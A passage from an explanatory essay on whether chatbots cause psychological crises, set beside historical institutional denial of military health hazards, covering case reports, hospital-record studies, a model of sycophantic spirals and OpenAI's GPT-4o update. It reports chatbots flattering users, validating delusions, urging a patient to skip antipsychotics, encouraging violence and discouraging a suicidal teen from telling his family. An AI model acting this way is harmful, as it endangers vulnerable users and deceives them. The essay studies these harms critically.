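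The model predicts more denial where people cannot easily leave, since they have to live with their colleagues' mistakes. It also predicts that denial will pass down a hierarchy. A leader's errors can ruin his subordinates, while theirs hardly affect him, so they tend to adopt his view of the facts. The groups most at risk are those working with new and complex technologies that usually bring benefits but occasionally cause a disaster. An army in wartime fits this description well, because its soldiers cannot resign and their lives depend on their superiors' decisions.

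Bénabou had no formal study of such denial inside a firm or government, and relied on experiments with individuals and on histories of disasters. What people do when nobody is checking can help distinguish denial from concealment. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, kept on average 58% of their pension savings in its shares, which they are unlikely to have done if they had known the truth. Elmo Zumwalt ordered spraying in the part of Vietnam where his own son was serving. He evidently thought it was safe, but he may have been unaware of the danger rather than in denial about it.

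Other officials acted as though they fully understood the bad news. The British army would not let Charles Myers publish on shell shock in 1917, and the CIA kept quiet about what it knew of the Khamisiyah depot. In the model, everyone sees the same news and some choose to forget it, but during the dispute over the Agent Orange study, the critical reviews never reached the White House.

The model also fits a benefits office less well than an army, because it applies only when a group's members suffer from one another's denial. When a benefits office refuses valid claims, the veterans suffer, and an official who privately accepts the truth loses little. Concern for the budget is a simpler explanation there.

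Where the model applies, it supports protecting dissenters in advance. Bénabou shows that a group prone to harmful denial is better off if it first adopts rules that force bad news into the open, even though its members may all want to silence the messenger when the news arrives. In 2008 Dan Clare, an airman in Iraq, gave journalists a Pentagon memo on the dangers of burning waste in open pits. The government opened a registry for exposed troops in 2014 and created a broad presumption that certain illnesses were caused by service in 2022.

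### How the causes feed one another

The same patterns recur across these histories, often in institutions that had little else in common:

- The institution that used the technology also kept the exposure record, or failed to keep one.
- The people who noticed the illness first were often the sufferers or those who dealt with them daily, and they had no comparison group.
- Officials read "insufficient evidence" as "no effect".
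- Doctors filled the gap with stress or temperament, usually without testing that explanation as strictly as the others.
- The burden of proof fell on the person with the least access to the records.
- Critical findings stopped before they reached the people who made the decision.
- An outside force moved the institution in the end, such as a court, a journalist or a legislature. Congress had to create eight of the sixteen American presumptions itself.

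Blame on its own looks like the weakest of the four explanations, because people nobody despised, such as the families at Camp Lejeune, waited as long as anyone. It does more damage when the evidence is poor, because there is then no test to correct a doctor who has blamed the patient's character for the illness.

The case for waiting is strongest for cancer compensation in the early 1980s, when independent judges also found the proof lacking, but it does not excuse failing to look for evidence of harm.

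Honest uncertainty probably accounts for much of the early delay, and the institution's interests for much of the later delay. The two are hard to separate because uncertainty can serve the institution's interests. Suppose a proper exposure record would cost a department $5 million and has a 10% chance of proving claims worth $1 billion. For the public, $5 million is a small price for learning whether people have been hurt. For the department, the expected cost is $105 million. An official can decline to fund the record for ordinary reasons, without intending to hide anything. Twenty years later, without that record, his successors can truthfully say that the evidence is too weak to justify paying claims.

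## Whether chatbots cause psychological crises

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them, has documented almost 300 delusional spirals, and journalists have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as signs of an urgent problem. The problem may be urgent, but these accounts, like the list of sick veterans that Maude DeVictor compiled in Chicago in the 1970s, come from people who sought help, and they have no comparison group.

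Some of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots would have become psychotic anyway. A chatbot caused a crisis only if the person would have stayed well, or been less ill, without it.

### Four roles for a chatbot

Software engineer Matthew Flathers, patient representative Spencer Roux and psychiatrist John Torous argue that the label "AI psychosis" covers several different things. Their 2026 paper, summarized by their Division of Digital Psychiatry in Boston, sorts cases by which of four roles the chatbot played. Their examples seem to fit these roles as follows.

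| Role | What happens | Reported case | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | A previously healthy person develops symptoms | A father asked about pi, talked to a chatbot for over 300 hours, and came to believe in formulas that alter reality | Users fall ill more often than comparable people who do not use chatbots |
| Amplifier | Existing symptoms get worse | A chatbot agreed with the distorted beliefs of an Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis | Patients who use chatbots heavily do worse than comparable patients who do not, and improve when they stop |
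| Co-author | The user and the chatbot develop a harmful story or plan together | A man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his AI companion encouraged his plan to kill the Queen | The log shows the plan growing through the chatbot's replies |
| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | A Florida man grieved for a ChatGPT persona he had lost, and died in an encounter with police | The illness takes the same course without a chatbot, and only its theme differs |

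Torous distinguishes between a chatbot as the object of a delusion and as an amplifier of illness in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). In the first case, a man who is developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but he would probably develop schizophrenia without it. In the second, a patient may be managing a diagnosed illness well until an imaginary romance with a chatbot keeps him awake all night. People have long had delusions about radio and television, and nobody thinks that television makes people psychotic, but a chatbot differs from a television because it replies to the user.

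Torous, who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients with chatbot-related psychosis after reading the news. The wave did not come, and he now considers cases in which a chatbot is the catalyst very rare.

His description of a catalyst covers only people who were unlikely to develop the illness, which leaves out an important group. A woman with a family history of schizophrenia might have stayed well all her life if she had never used a chatbot. She doesn't fit his description because she was always at risk, yet the chatbot caused her illness in the same sense that shelling caused the breakdown of the one soldier in ten who could not bear it.

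### Patients whose doctors read the conversations

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional in San Francisco, "Ms. A", who had never been psychotic or manic. After what she called a 36-hour sleep deficit, she began using GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot replied that it could not replace him. She pressed it through another sleepless night, and it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could communicate with her brother. She went home after seven days, free of delusions and taking an antipsychotic.

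Her doctors read the log and concluded that the chatbot had helped form the delusion, which a television could not have done. But Ms. A also had depression, took a stimulant for attention deficit disorder, had hardly slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Stimulants and lost sleep can both trigger psychosis. Three months later she relapsed after stopping the antipsychotic, restarting the stimulant and losing sleep while traveling. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. So she could become psychotic without a flattering chatbot, at least after a first episode.

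Danish psychiatrists described a case in August 2026 that has fewer other possible explanations. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT told him that his ideas were groundbreaking and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. He took no drugs, and his smartwatch showed he generally slept about eight hours a night. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full-time, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

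He had been under strain, with a relative dying, both parents newly ill and a thesis to finish. Many people also have their first manic episode in their twenties. He and his psychiatrists believe his episode would not have happened without ChatGPT, but nobody can check that in an individual case.

The case also weakens Torous's argument from the absence of a wave of cases, because clinics that do not ask about chatbots will identify few of the patients harmed by them. The student told the emergency staff, who did not pursue this, that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT. The connection came out months later, when he read a newspaper article about American cases and contacted the journalist.

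Evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing illness is easier to accept than evidence that they can cause one, because the claim assumes a smaller effect. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for a first episode of psychosis. He spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. His doctors switched him to monthly injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot, and his delusions weakened over about three months. Because both changes happened together, it is unclear how much each one helped. But advice to skip an antipsychotic is dangerous whether or not the chatbot also strengthened his delusions.

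*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes another patient, a man in his thirties whose mania followed heavy drug use. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, amplifying an illness that drugs had started.

### What hospital records show

Case reports are weak evidence of how often such crises happen, since doctors publish the striking ones. Søren Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who warned of the risk in 2023, and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found at least one of these in 126 patients' notes. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have contributed to symptoms in 38 of these patients. Eleven of the 38 had delusions,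 six were suicidal or harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder, so most of the suspected harm was not psychosis. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots in ways that could help them, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls these patients "the tip of the iceberg", but he accepts that the number of such notes probably grew partly because staff became more aware of chatbots. He thinks doctors know enough to say that chatbots are risky for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia. Torous's doubts are about people who are not already ill, so the two disagree less than it appears.

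The largest American study seems at first to contradict Torous. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups:

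- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, which the researchers called AI psychosis. Of these, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not record any use of a chatbot. Eight of them were in a first episode.
- 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to find recipes. Three were in a first episode.

A first psychotic episode can happen to someone who has been ill in other ways for years, so the 61% does not show that chatbots are making healthy people psychotic. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had one too. When the researchers applied the four roles, they counted 18 amplifiers, six objects, only three catalysts and no co-authors. They could not place one patient.

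The way doctors take notes may also have raised the 61%. A doctor who meets a psychotic patient for the first time takes a full history and looks for a trigger, while one who has treated someone's schizophrenia for ten years may never ask about chatbots. The study compared these patients only with others whose notes mentioned AI. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk of a first episode, researchers would also need to know how many heavy users stayed well.

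Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis may make people especially vulnerable to a chatbot. That is plausible, since a belief that is still forming may be easier to strengthen. They also report that 24 of the 28 interactions appeared in the notes after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But more than half of the study period came after its release, and many more people were using chatbots by then. The researchers say their design cannot establish a cause.

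### What users and chatbots wrote

Conversation logs preserve what each side wrote, so they do not depend on memory, unlike Gulf War veterans' accounts of the pills they took. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to label the logs. They checked 560 labels by hand and found that the model agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another.

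Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots described themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their own messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. When users wrote about violence, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that they had to kill its employees, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

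These figures make it hard to argue that chatbots only reflected what users brought to them. But the study had no comparison group, and it left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. If 80% of a chatbot's replies to an accountant asking about spreadsheets are also sycophantic, the figure doesn't help explain what set these 19 people apart. Moore and colleagues also found that romantic messages, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may have kept people talking, or they may just have been more likely to come up the longer people talked.

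*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. About half the people wrote about themselves, and the rest wrote about a relative, partner or friend. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Job loss, broken relationships and hospital admission were common, and four reports described a suicide. Some of the 19 chat logs in the other study also came through the Human Line Project, so the two studies may describe some of the same people.

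In 45% of the reports, the clinicians suspected that a mental illness had appeared for the first time. This would be strong evidence for the catalyst role if it were reliable, but the two clinicians who read each report often disagreed about it. Only 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though the form for relatives and friends did not ask about one. Among people writing about themselves, 55% had a diagnosis.

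The form asked relatives and friends whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive, which may help explain why this was the most common theme among the delusions. Someone who believes this is not necessarily ill. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a July 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said that AI systems are already conscious.

Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal and say the reports cannot show how common the harm is or what caused it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, similarly concludes that the evidence on AI-associated psychosis can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

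### How flattery could mislead a perfect reasoner

One objection to the causal claim is that only someone who was already irrational would believe a flattering chatbot. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of a user who always reasons correctly from what she is told. She wants to know whether, for example, vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she begins with no opinion, and each round of the conversation has four steps:

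1. She states an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot tells her one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one tells her whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
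4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A fact that supports the falsehood is 3/2 times as likely to turn up if the falsehood is true, so each one multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 3/2. Each fact that supports the truth multiplies them by 2/3. If she starts at even odds, one misleading reply raises her confidence in the falsehood to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Each increase makes her more likely to state the false belief again, and a sycophantic chatbot will then support it. Once she has heard twelve more replies for the falsehood than for the truth, her odds are (3/2)¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of the falsehood.

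Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The chance that an impartial chatbot ever misleads a simulated user is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, while a chatbot that was always sycophantic misled half of them. Even a chatbot that flattered in only a tenth of its replies misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the chatbot could report only true facts, but could choose which ones. At least one of the two facts will support the falsehood 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. A user who already believes the falsehood will hear it supported in up to 64% of replies, which is enough to make her more confident over time. In the other remedy, the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering her and tried to work out how much. Both remedies reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate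 them. Chandra and colleagues compare the chatbot to a prosecutor who can win more convictions by choosing which evidence to present, even if the judge knows the prosecutor is doing this.

The model shows that a person can spiral without reasoning badly, so the user's mind need not be the only thing to blame, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Its simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while most people also have friends, newspapers and doctors. She also starts out thinking the false idea is 50% likely. Someone who gives an outlandish idea a 1% chance will seldom mention it, so a sycophantic chatbot will usually end up confirming the truth. Chandra and colleagues estimate that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, but that figure may be too high here, because it comes from the mathematical and medical test in which models gave up a correct answer only about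 one time in seven. A confident false belief is also only one part of psychosis, and someone can be sure of a bad theory of physics without being ill.

### What OpenAI's weekly figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Some users may be in both groups.

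OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that a system for finding something so rare must accept some false positives. If the system flags 7 of every 10,000 users, the estimate is 0.07%. Those seven could include four of the five users who really show signs of psychosis or mania, or the only user who does, with the rest wrongly flagged.

Even an accurate count would not show whether chatbots cause crises, because it does not compare users with people who don't use chatbots. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at three in the morning. A telephone helpline would record a far higher share of suicidal callers, but that would not mean helplines make people suicidal. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied are more troubling than OpenAI's percentages, because in a small number of cases the chatbot encouraged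 self-harm.

These percentages have also been compared with figures that measure something else. Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate, 0.013%, "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. Their figure is the share of mental health patients at one hospital whose doctors recorded, over more than three years, chatbot use that worsened psychosis. OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs in one week. The 38 of 53,974 patients in the Danish study also come to 0.07%, but both similarities to OpenAI's figure are coincidences.

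### How many users would become psychotic anyway

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64. They found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users fall ill at that rate, the number who do so each year by coincidence is

800,000,000 × 26.6/100,000 ≈ 213,000.

This figure is rough because the statistical margin on the rate allows a range of 176,000 to 254,000, most of the studies were European, and rates varied greatly by place. But it shows how many alarming stories could arise by chance. If just one in a hundred of these people had been talking intensively with a chatbot when the illness began, there would be more than 2,000 such cases a year, several times the number the Human Line Project has documented.

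By the same arithmetic, a real harm could go unnoticed. If chatbots raised every user's risk by 5% (a relative risk of 1.05), they would cause about 10,600 extra cases a year, but a single country might not notice its share. A country of 6 million, about the size of Denmark, would expect 1,596 new cases a year. If a third of its people used chatbots, 532 of those cases would be among users, and a 5% increase would add about 27. The yearly total varies by about 40 through chance alone (the square root of 1,596), so 27 extra cases would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

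Rates also change for other reasons. The University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* reports that the yearly rate among people aged 14 to 20 in Ontario rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026) gives the period as 1997 to 2023, so nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT could have had any effect. The rise averaged about 1.8% a year, enough to add 5% in less than three years. Among people aged 21 to 50, the rate was stable or fell. Anyone comparing rates before and after 2022 will have to allow for trends like these.

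People who see no large increase in new patients are right that chatbots have probably not doubled the rate of psychosis, but a smaller effect could still harm thousands of people.

### Whether it should be a diagnosis

Doctors cannot count cases until they agree on what a case is, and some would like AI-associated psychosis to become a separate diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues set out the arguments for and against. In favor, a separate diagnosis would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, which the Danish emergency staff did not do. It could also lead to specific treatments and would put pressure on companies and regulators. Gaming disorder is a precedent, since people became more aware of problem gaming after the disorder entered the international list of diseases.

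Supporters can also point out that the reported cases look unusual. Most of the patients have delusions but few hallucinations, and they lack the usual disordered speech. Patients with schizophrenia often resent feeling that an outside force controls their thoughts, whereas some of these users willingly let the chatbot make their decisions. The closest existing concept is *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion.

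One argument against a new diagnosis is that doctors can already describe these patients using existing ones. They might diagnose a brief psychotic episode or a relapse and record the chatbot as a source of stress, as they would a bereavement. The popular label, "AI psychosis", also implies a cause that nobody has established. It may stigmatize patients, and it leaves out people whose chatbot use worsens an eating disorder or an obsession. People who have heard the label may also begin to interpret their own experiences through it, which would change the condition that doctors are trying to define.

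Au Yeung and colleagues do not take a side, but they want doctors, AI researchers and patients to agree on a working definition. A definition of AI psychosis that required chatbot use would have the same fault as the proposed "silicone" illness, which only women with breast implants could have. Researchers could avoid this by defining the illness by its symptoms alone, such as grandiose delusions without hallucinations, and recording chatbot use separately. Au Yeung and colleagues have drafted questions for that record about how long and how late at night patients talk to a chatbot, whether they have named it, and what happens when they stop.

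### Studies that could settle the question

Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that Østergaard's first proposal was for doctors to publish more case reports. Other doctors can learn from these what to look for, but no number of case reports would give a relative risk. To calculate that, researchers need to know how much people used chatbots and which of them fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a connection.

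The most direct test is to link usage data, which the companies hold, to health records, with the users' consent. This could reveal a harm that doesn't show up in national statistics. An average relative risk of 1.05 might mean that the risk doubles for one user in twenty and stays the same for everyone else. In the country of 6 million, one user in twenty would be 100,000 people. About 27 of them would become psychotic in a year anyway, or 53 if their risk doubled. Chance variation on 27 cases is only about 5, so the same extra cases that were undetectable in the national total would be obvious in this group.

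Researchers could then look for a dose–response relationship, in which heavier use goes with more illness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article on how to assess chatbots' safety, cites surveys that suggest a link between the amount of use and poor mental health. But the illness may come first. In the months before a psychotic episode, many people sleep badly and withdraw from their friends, and someone who is awake and alone at night has more time for a chatbot. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only use from at least a year before the first symptoms, but that would also exclude anyone who, like the Danish student, spiraled within weeks.

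A better test is to compare how common crises are before and after a company makes its model more sycophantic, since users do not become more vulnerable on the day of the change. If sycophancy causes crises, they should become more common after the change and less common once the company reverses it. Researchers could first use tests on simulated users, such as DelusionEval, to identify which changes are worth studying.

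There is already a hint of such a pattern. In the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, and in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o was too sycophantic. But by then more people were using chatbots, and newspapers had begun to write about delusions. ChatGPT had also changed in another way in April, when it gained the ability to remember earlier conversations.

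A comparison with another company's chatbot would remove some of these doubts. Suppose monthly crises per 100,000 heavy users rise from 10 to 15 for the changed chatbot and from 10 to 12 for an unchanged one. Growing awareness or a stressful spring could explain the increase of two in both groups, and the change to the model would be the most likely explanation for the other three cases.

Software companies often release a change to a randomly chosen share of their users first. This would allow an even better comparison, because apart from the change, the two groups would differ only by chance, but the groups would have to be very large. With ten million people in each, about 220 per group would develop a psychotic disorder within a month even without the change, and the change would have to raise the risk by about 20% for the difference to stand out from chance. Few institutions studying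 a suspected harm have ever had groups that large, but a company whose chatbot has 800 million weekly users could form them.

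## Whether AI companies are repeating the pattern

In April 2025 OpenAI ran a test of this kind on a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The test measured whether people liked the new version and came back to it, but not whether any of them became ill. People liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its staff thought it flattered users too much.

Critics of AI companies see the same pattern at OpenAI. The company had early warnings, held the records, and judged its product by a measure that suited its business. When a family sued over their son's death, OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the boy's own history. Defenders can answer that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, replaced the model within four months, and then published an estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. By contrast, the British army tried to keep shell shock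 out of the newspapers, and the Pentagon took more than four years to confirm what had happened at Khamisiyah.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) reconstructs most of these events from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### Warnings before 2025

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the company Replika was using OpenAI's language model to run AI companions, and many of its users fell in love with them. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues thought adults should be free to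 use the technology as they liked, but OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The first published warning that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis came from outside the company. Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist, proposed this in 2023 as a hypothesis, with no series of patients to support it.

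In 2024 OpenAI and MIT studied how ChatGPT affected its users' emotional lives. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but the result gave OpenAI a reason to watch its heaviest users.

Krueger's word "foreseen" is therefore fair for emotional dependence and self-harm. For delusions, the company had at most a psychiatrist's guess.

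### The update that staff doubted

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked several senior colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not for signs of mental distress.

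Unlike the warnings in the three wars, these emails were not complaints. A man who believes he has solved physics may want to thank the company that helped him, whereas a veteran with a rash wants a doctor to explain it.

OpenAI was also preparing an update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many versions and tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on some of ChatGPT's users. People preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, but it had no finished test for it, so the team had only its impression to set against the usage figures. The company released HH on 25 April.

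Usage figures can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a million people try a new version of a chatbot, the number who return each day rises from 500,000 to 510,000, and ten people have a crisis they would otherwise have avoided. If nobody counts crises, the company sees only the 10,000 extra daily users. It may even count the ten as successes, because they now talk to the chatbot for hours every day.

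Users objected to HH at once. One jokingly asked it whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. By 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Engineers found that in training they had given too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, the weakness one would expect in a system that learns from people's preferences.

OpenAI's withdrawal of HH only partly solved the problem. The company went back to GG, a version from late March, because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. It remained the default until August. The people who forced the withdrawal had noticed the flattery and disliked it. Users who believed it had little reason to complain.

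In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which agreed less readily and challenged delusional ideas. Some users protested that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, and within days the company let paying customers choose GPT-4o again. After a further update in October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

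### Seven months or five years

The length of the delay depends on when the clock starts and which response stops it.

| Starting point | To the withdrawal of HH, April 2025 | To GPT-5, August 2025 | To published figures, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger's tests, 2020 | About 5 years | About 5 years | About 5 years |
| Launch of ChatGPT, late 2022 | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 11 months |
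| Østergaard's warning, 2023 | Under 2 years | About 2 years | Just over 2 years |
| Emails to executives, March 2025 | 1 month | 5 months | 7 months |

March 2025 is the fairest starting point for judging how quickly OpenAI reacted to signs of delusional spirals, because executives say they had not seen the behaviour before then. An earlier date is better for judging whether the company looked for problems when it had reason to.

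OpenAI published figures just under three years after the first exposure, the same starting point DAV and MOAA used for military hazards. That would place chatbots among the quickest cases on their list, where the average wait was 31.4 years. The harm was also easier to detect than in most of the other cases, because it can appear within weeks and the software stores the conversations.

However, the company's recognition of harm is incomplete. It has counted users in apparent distress and changed its product, but it denies in court that ChatGPT caused the first death it was sued over. Similarly, in 1997 the Pentagon conceded the exposure at Khamisiyah but said that lasting illness was unlikely.

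An institution can also recognize a harm quickly and then retreat. The British army created an official category of shell shock wounds in 1915, about a year after the first cases, and spent the next two years making it harder for soldiers to qualify. OpenAI has not retracted its figures, but it soon came under pressure to reverse some of its changes. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He said the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

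### Growth and the measurement of harm

That memo and the release of HH are good evidence that commercial interest shaped OpenAI's decisions. The company replies that it seeks "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said it pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. That must often be true, since people come back to tools that work. But the number of returning users also rises when people come back because they cannot stop, so a company cannot tell from that number why they return.

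Other decisions went against OpenAI's immediate interest. It made GPT-5 the default even though the model was less agreeable. It also published its estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company concerned only with protecting itself would have kept that estimate private, since it gave journalists and lawyers an alarming figure to quote.

Self-interest therefore affected OpenAI differently than it affected the Department of Veterans Affairs, which resisted admitting harm. OpenAI admitted a problem fairly early but kept the measure of success that had helped to cause it.

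OpenAI also did much of the research on its own remedy. For the October 2025 update, it worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors, some of whom wrote ideal answers or rated the chatbot's replies. But the company decided what counted as an undesired response, chose the test conversations and calculated the results. It announced that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80%.

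OpenAI measured that fall against the version of GPT-5 it had released in August. Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39% fewer undesired responses about psychosis and similar emergencies, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about suicide. So for every 100 undesired responses from GPT-4o, the new model still gave between 48 and 61, depending on the topic.

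If GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o in August, the improvement over the older model should be the larger one, which makes the two sets of figures hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that the headline figures came mostly from everyday conversations, while the clinicians judged especially hard ones. Another is that the company's automated scoring was more lenient than the clinicians' ratings. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the automated scoring rated the new model 92% compliant and the August model 27%. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no single percentage is very reliable, though every method showed an improvement.

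### Blaming Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and started talking to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died on 11 April, aged 16, two weeks before the HH update was released, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents sued in August.

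OpenAI answered in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its main arguments: Raine had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and the full conversations showed that it had not caused his death. The company also cited its usage policies, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to PC Gamer, it said the family had quoted selectively and the court needed the full picture. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and said the company "tries to find fault in everyone else".

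It is fair for a court to hear the argument about Raine's history, because judging whether he would have died without ChatGPT requires knowing how ill he already was. But earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle that question, just as a soldier's existing weakness did not rule out the war as the cause of his breakdown.

The argument from the usage policies is weaker because it doesn't address causation. A suicidal 16-year-old is likely to break such a rule, and the company could expect some of its users to be suicidal. The 100 referrals help OpenAI's case because they show that the chatbot often gave the right advice, but they also hurt it because they show that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

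Altman has described those at risk as "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the number, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Even 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 40 million people. Most of them will never become psychotic, but a company with that many vulnerable customers has to design its product with them in mind.

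Outside court, OpenAI has partly done so. On the day the Raines sued, it published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), and it admitted that its protections could "degrade" in long conversations. It later added parental controls and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress (Carrier Management, 2025). So the company's engineers treated the problem as a fault in the product while its lawyers stressed the user's condition and conduct. Fear of liability explains this contrast better than contempt for the user does, because the company emphasized the boy's vulnerability when admitting a fault could cost it money.

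### What the companies could have measured

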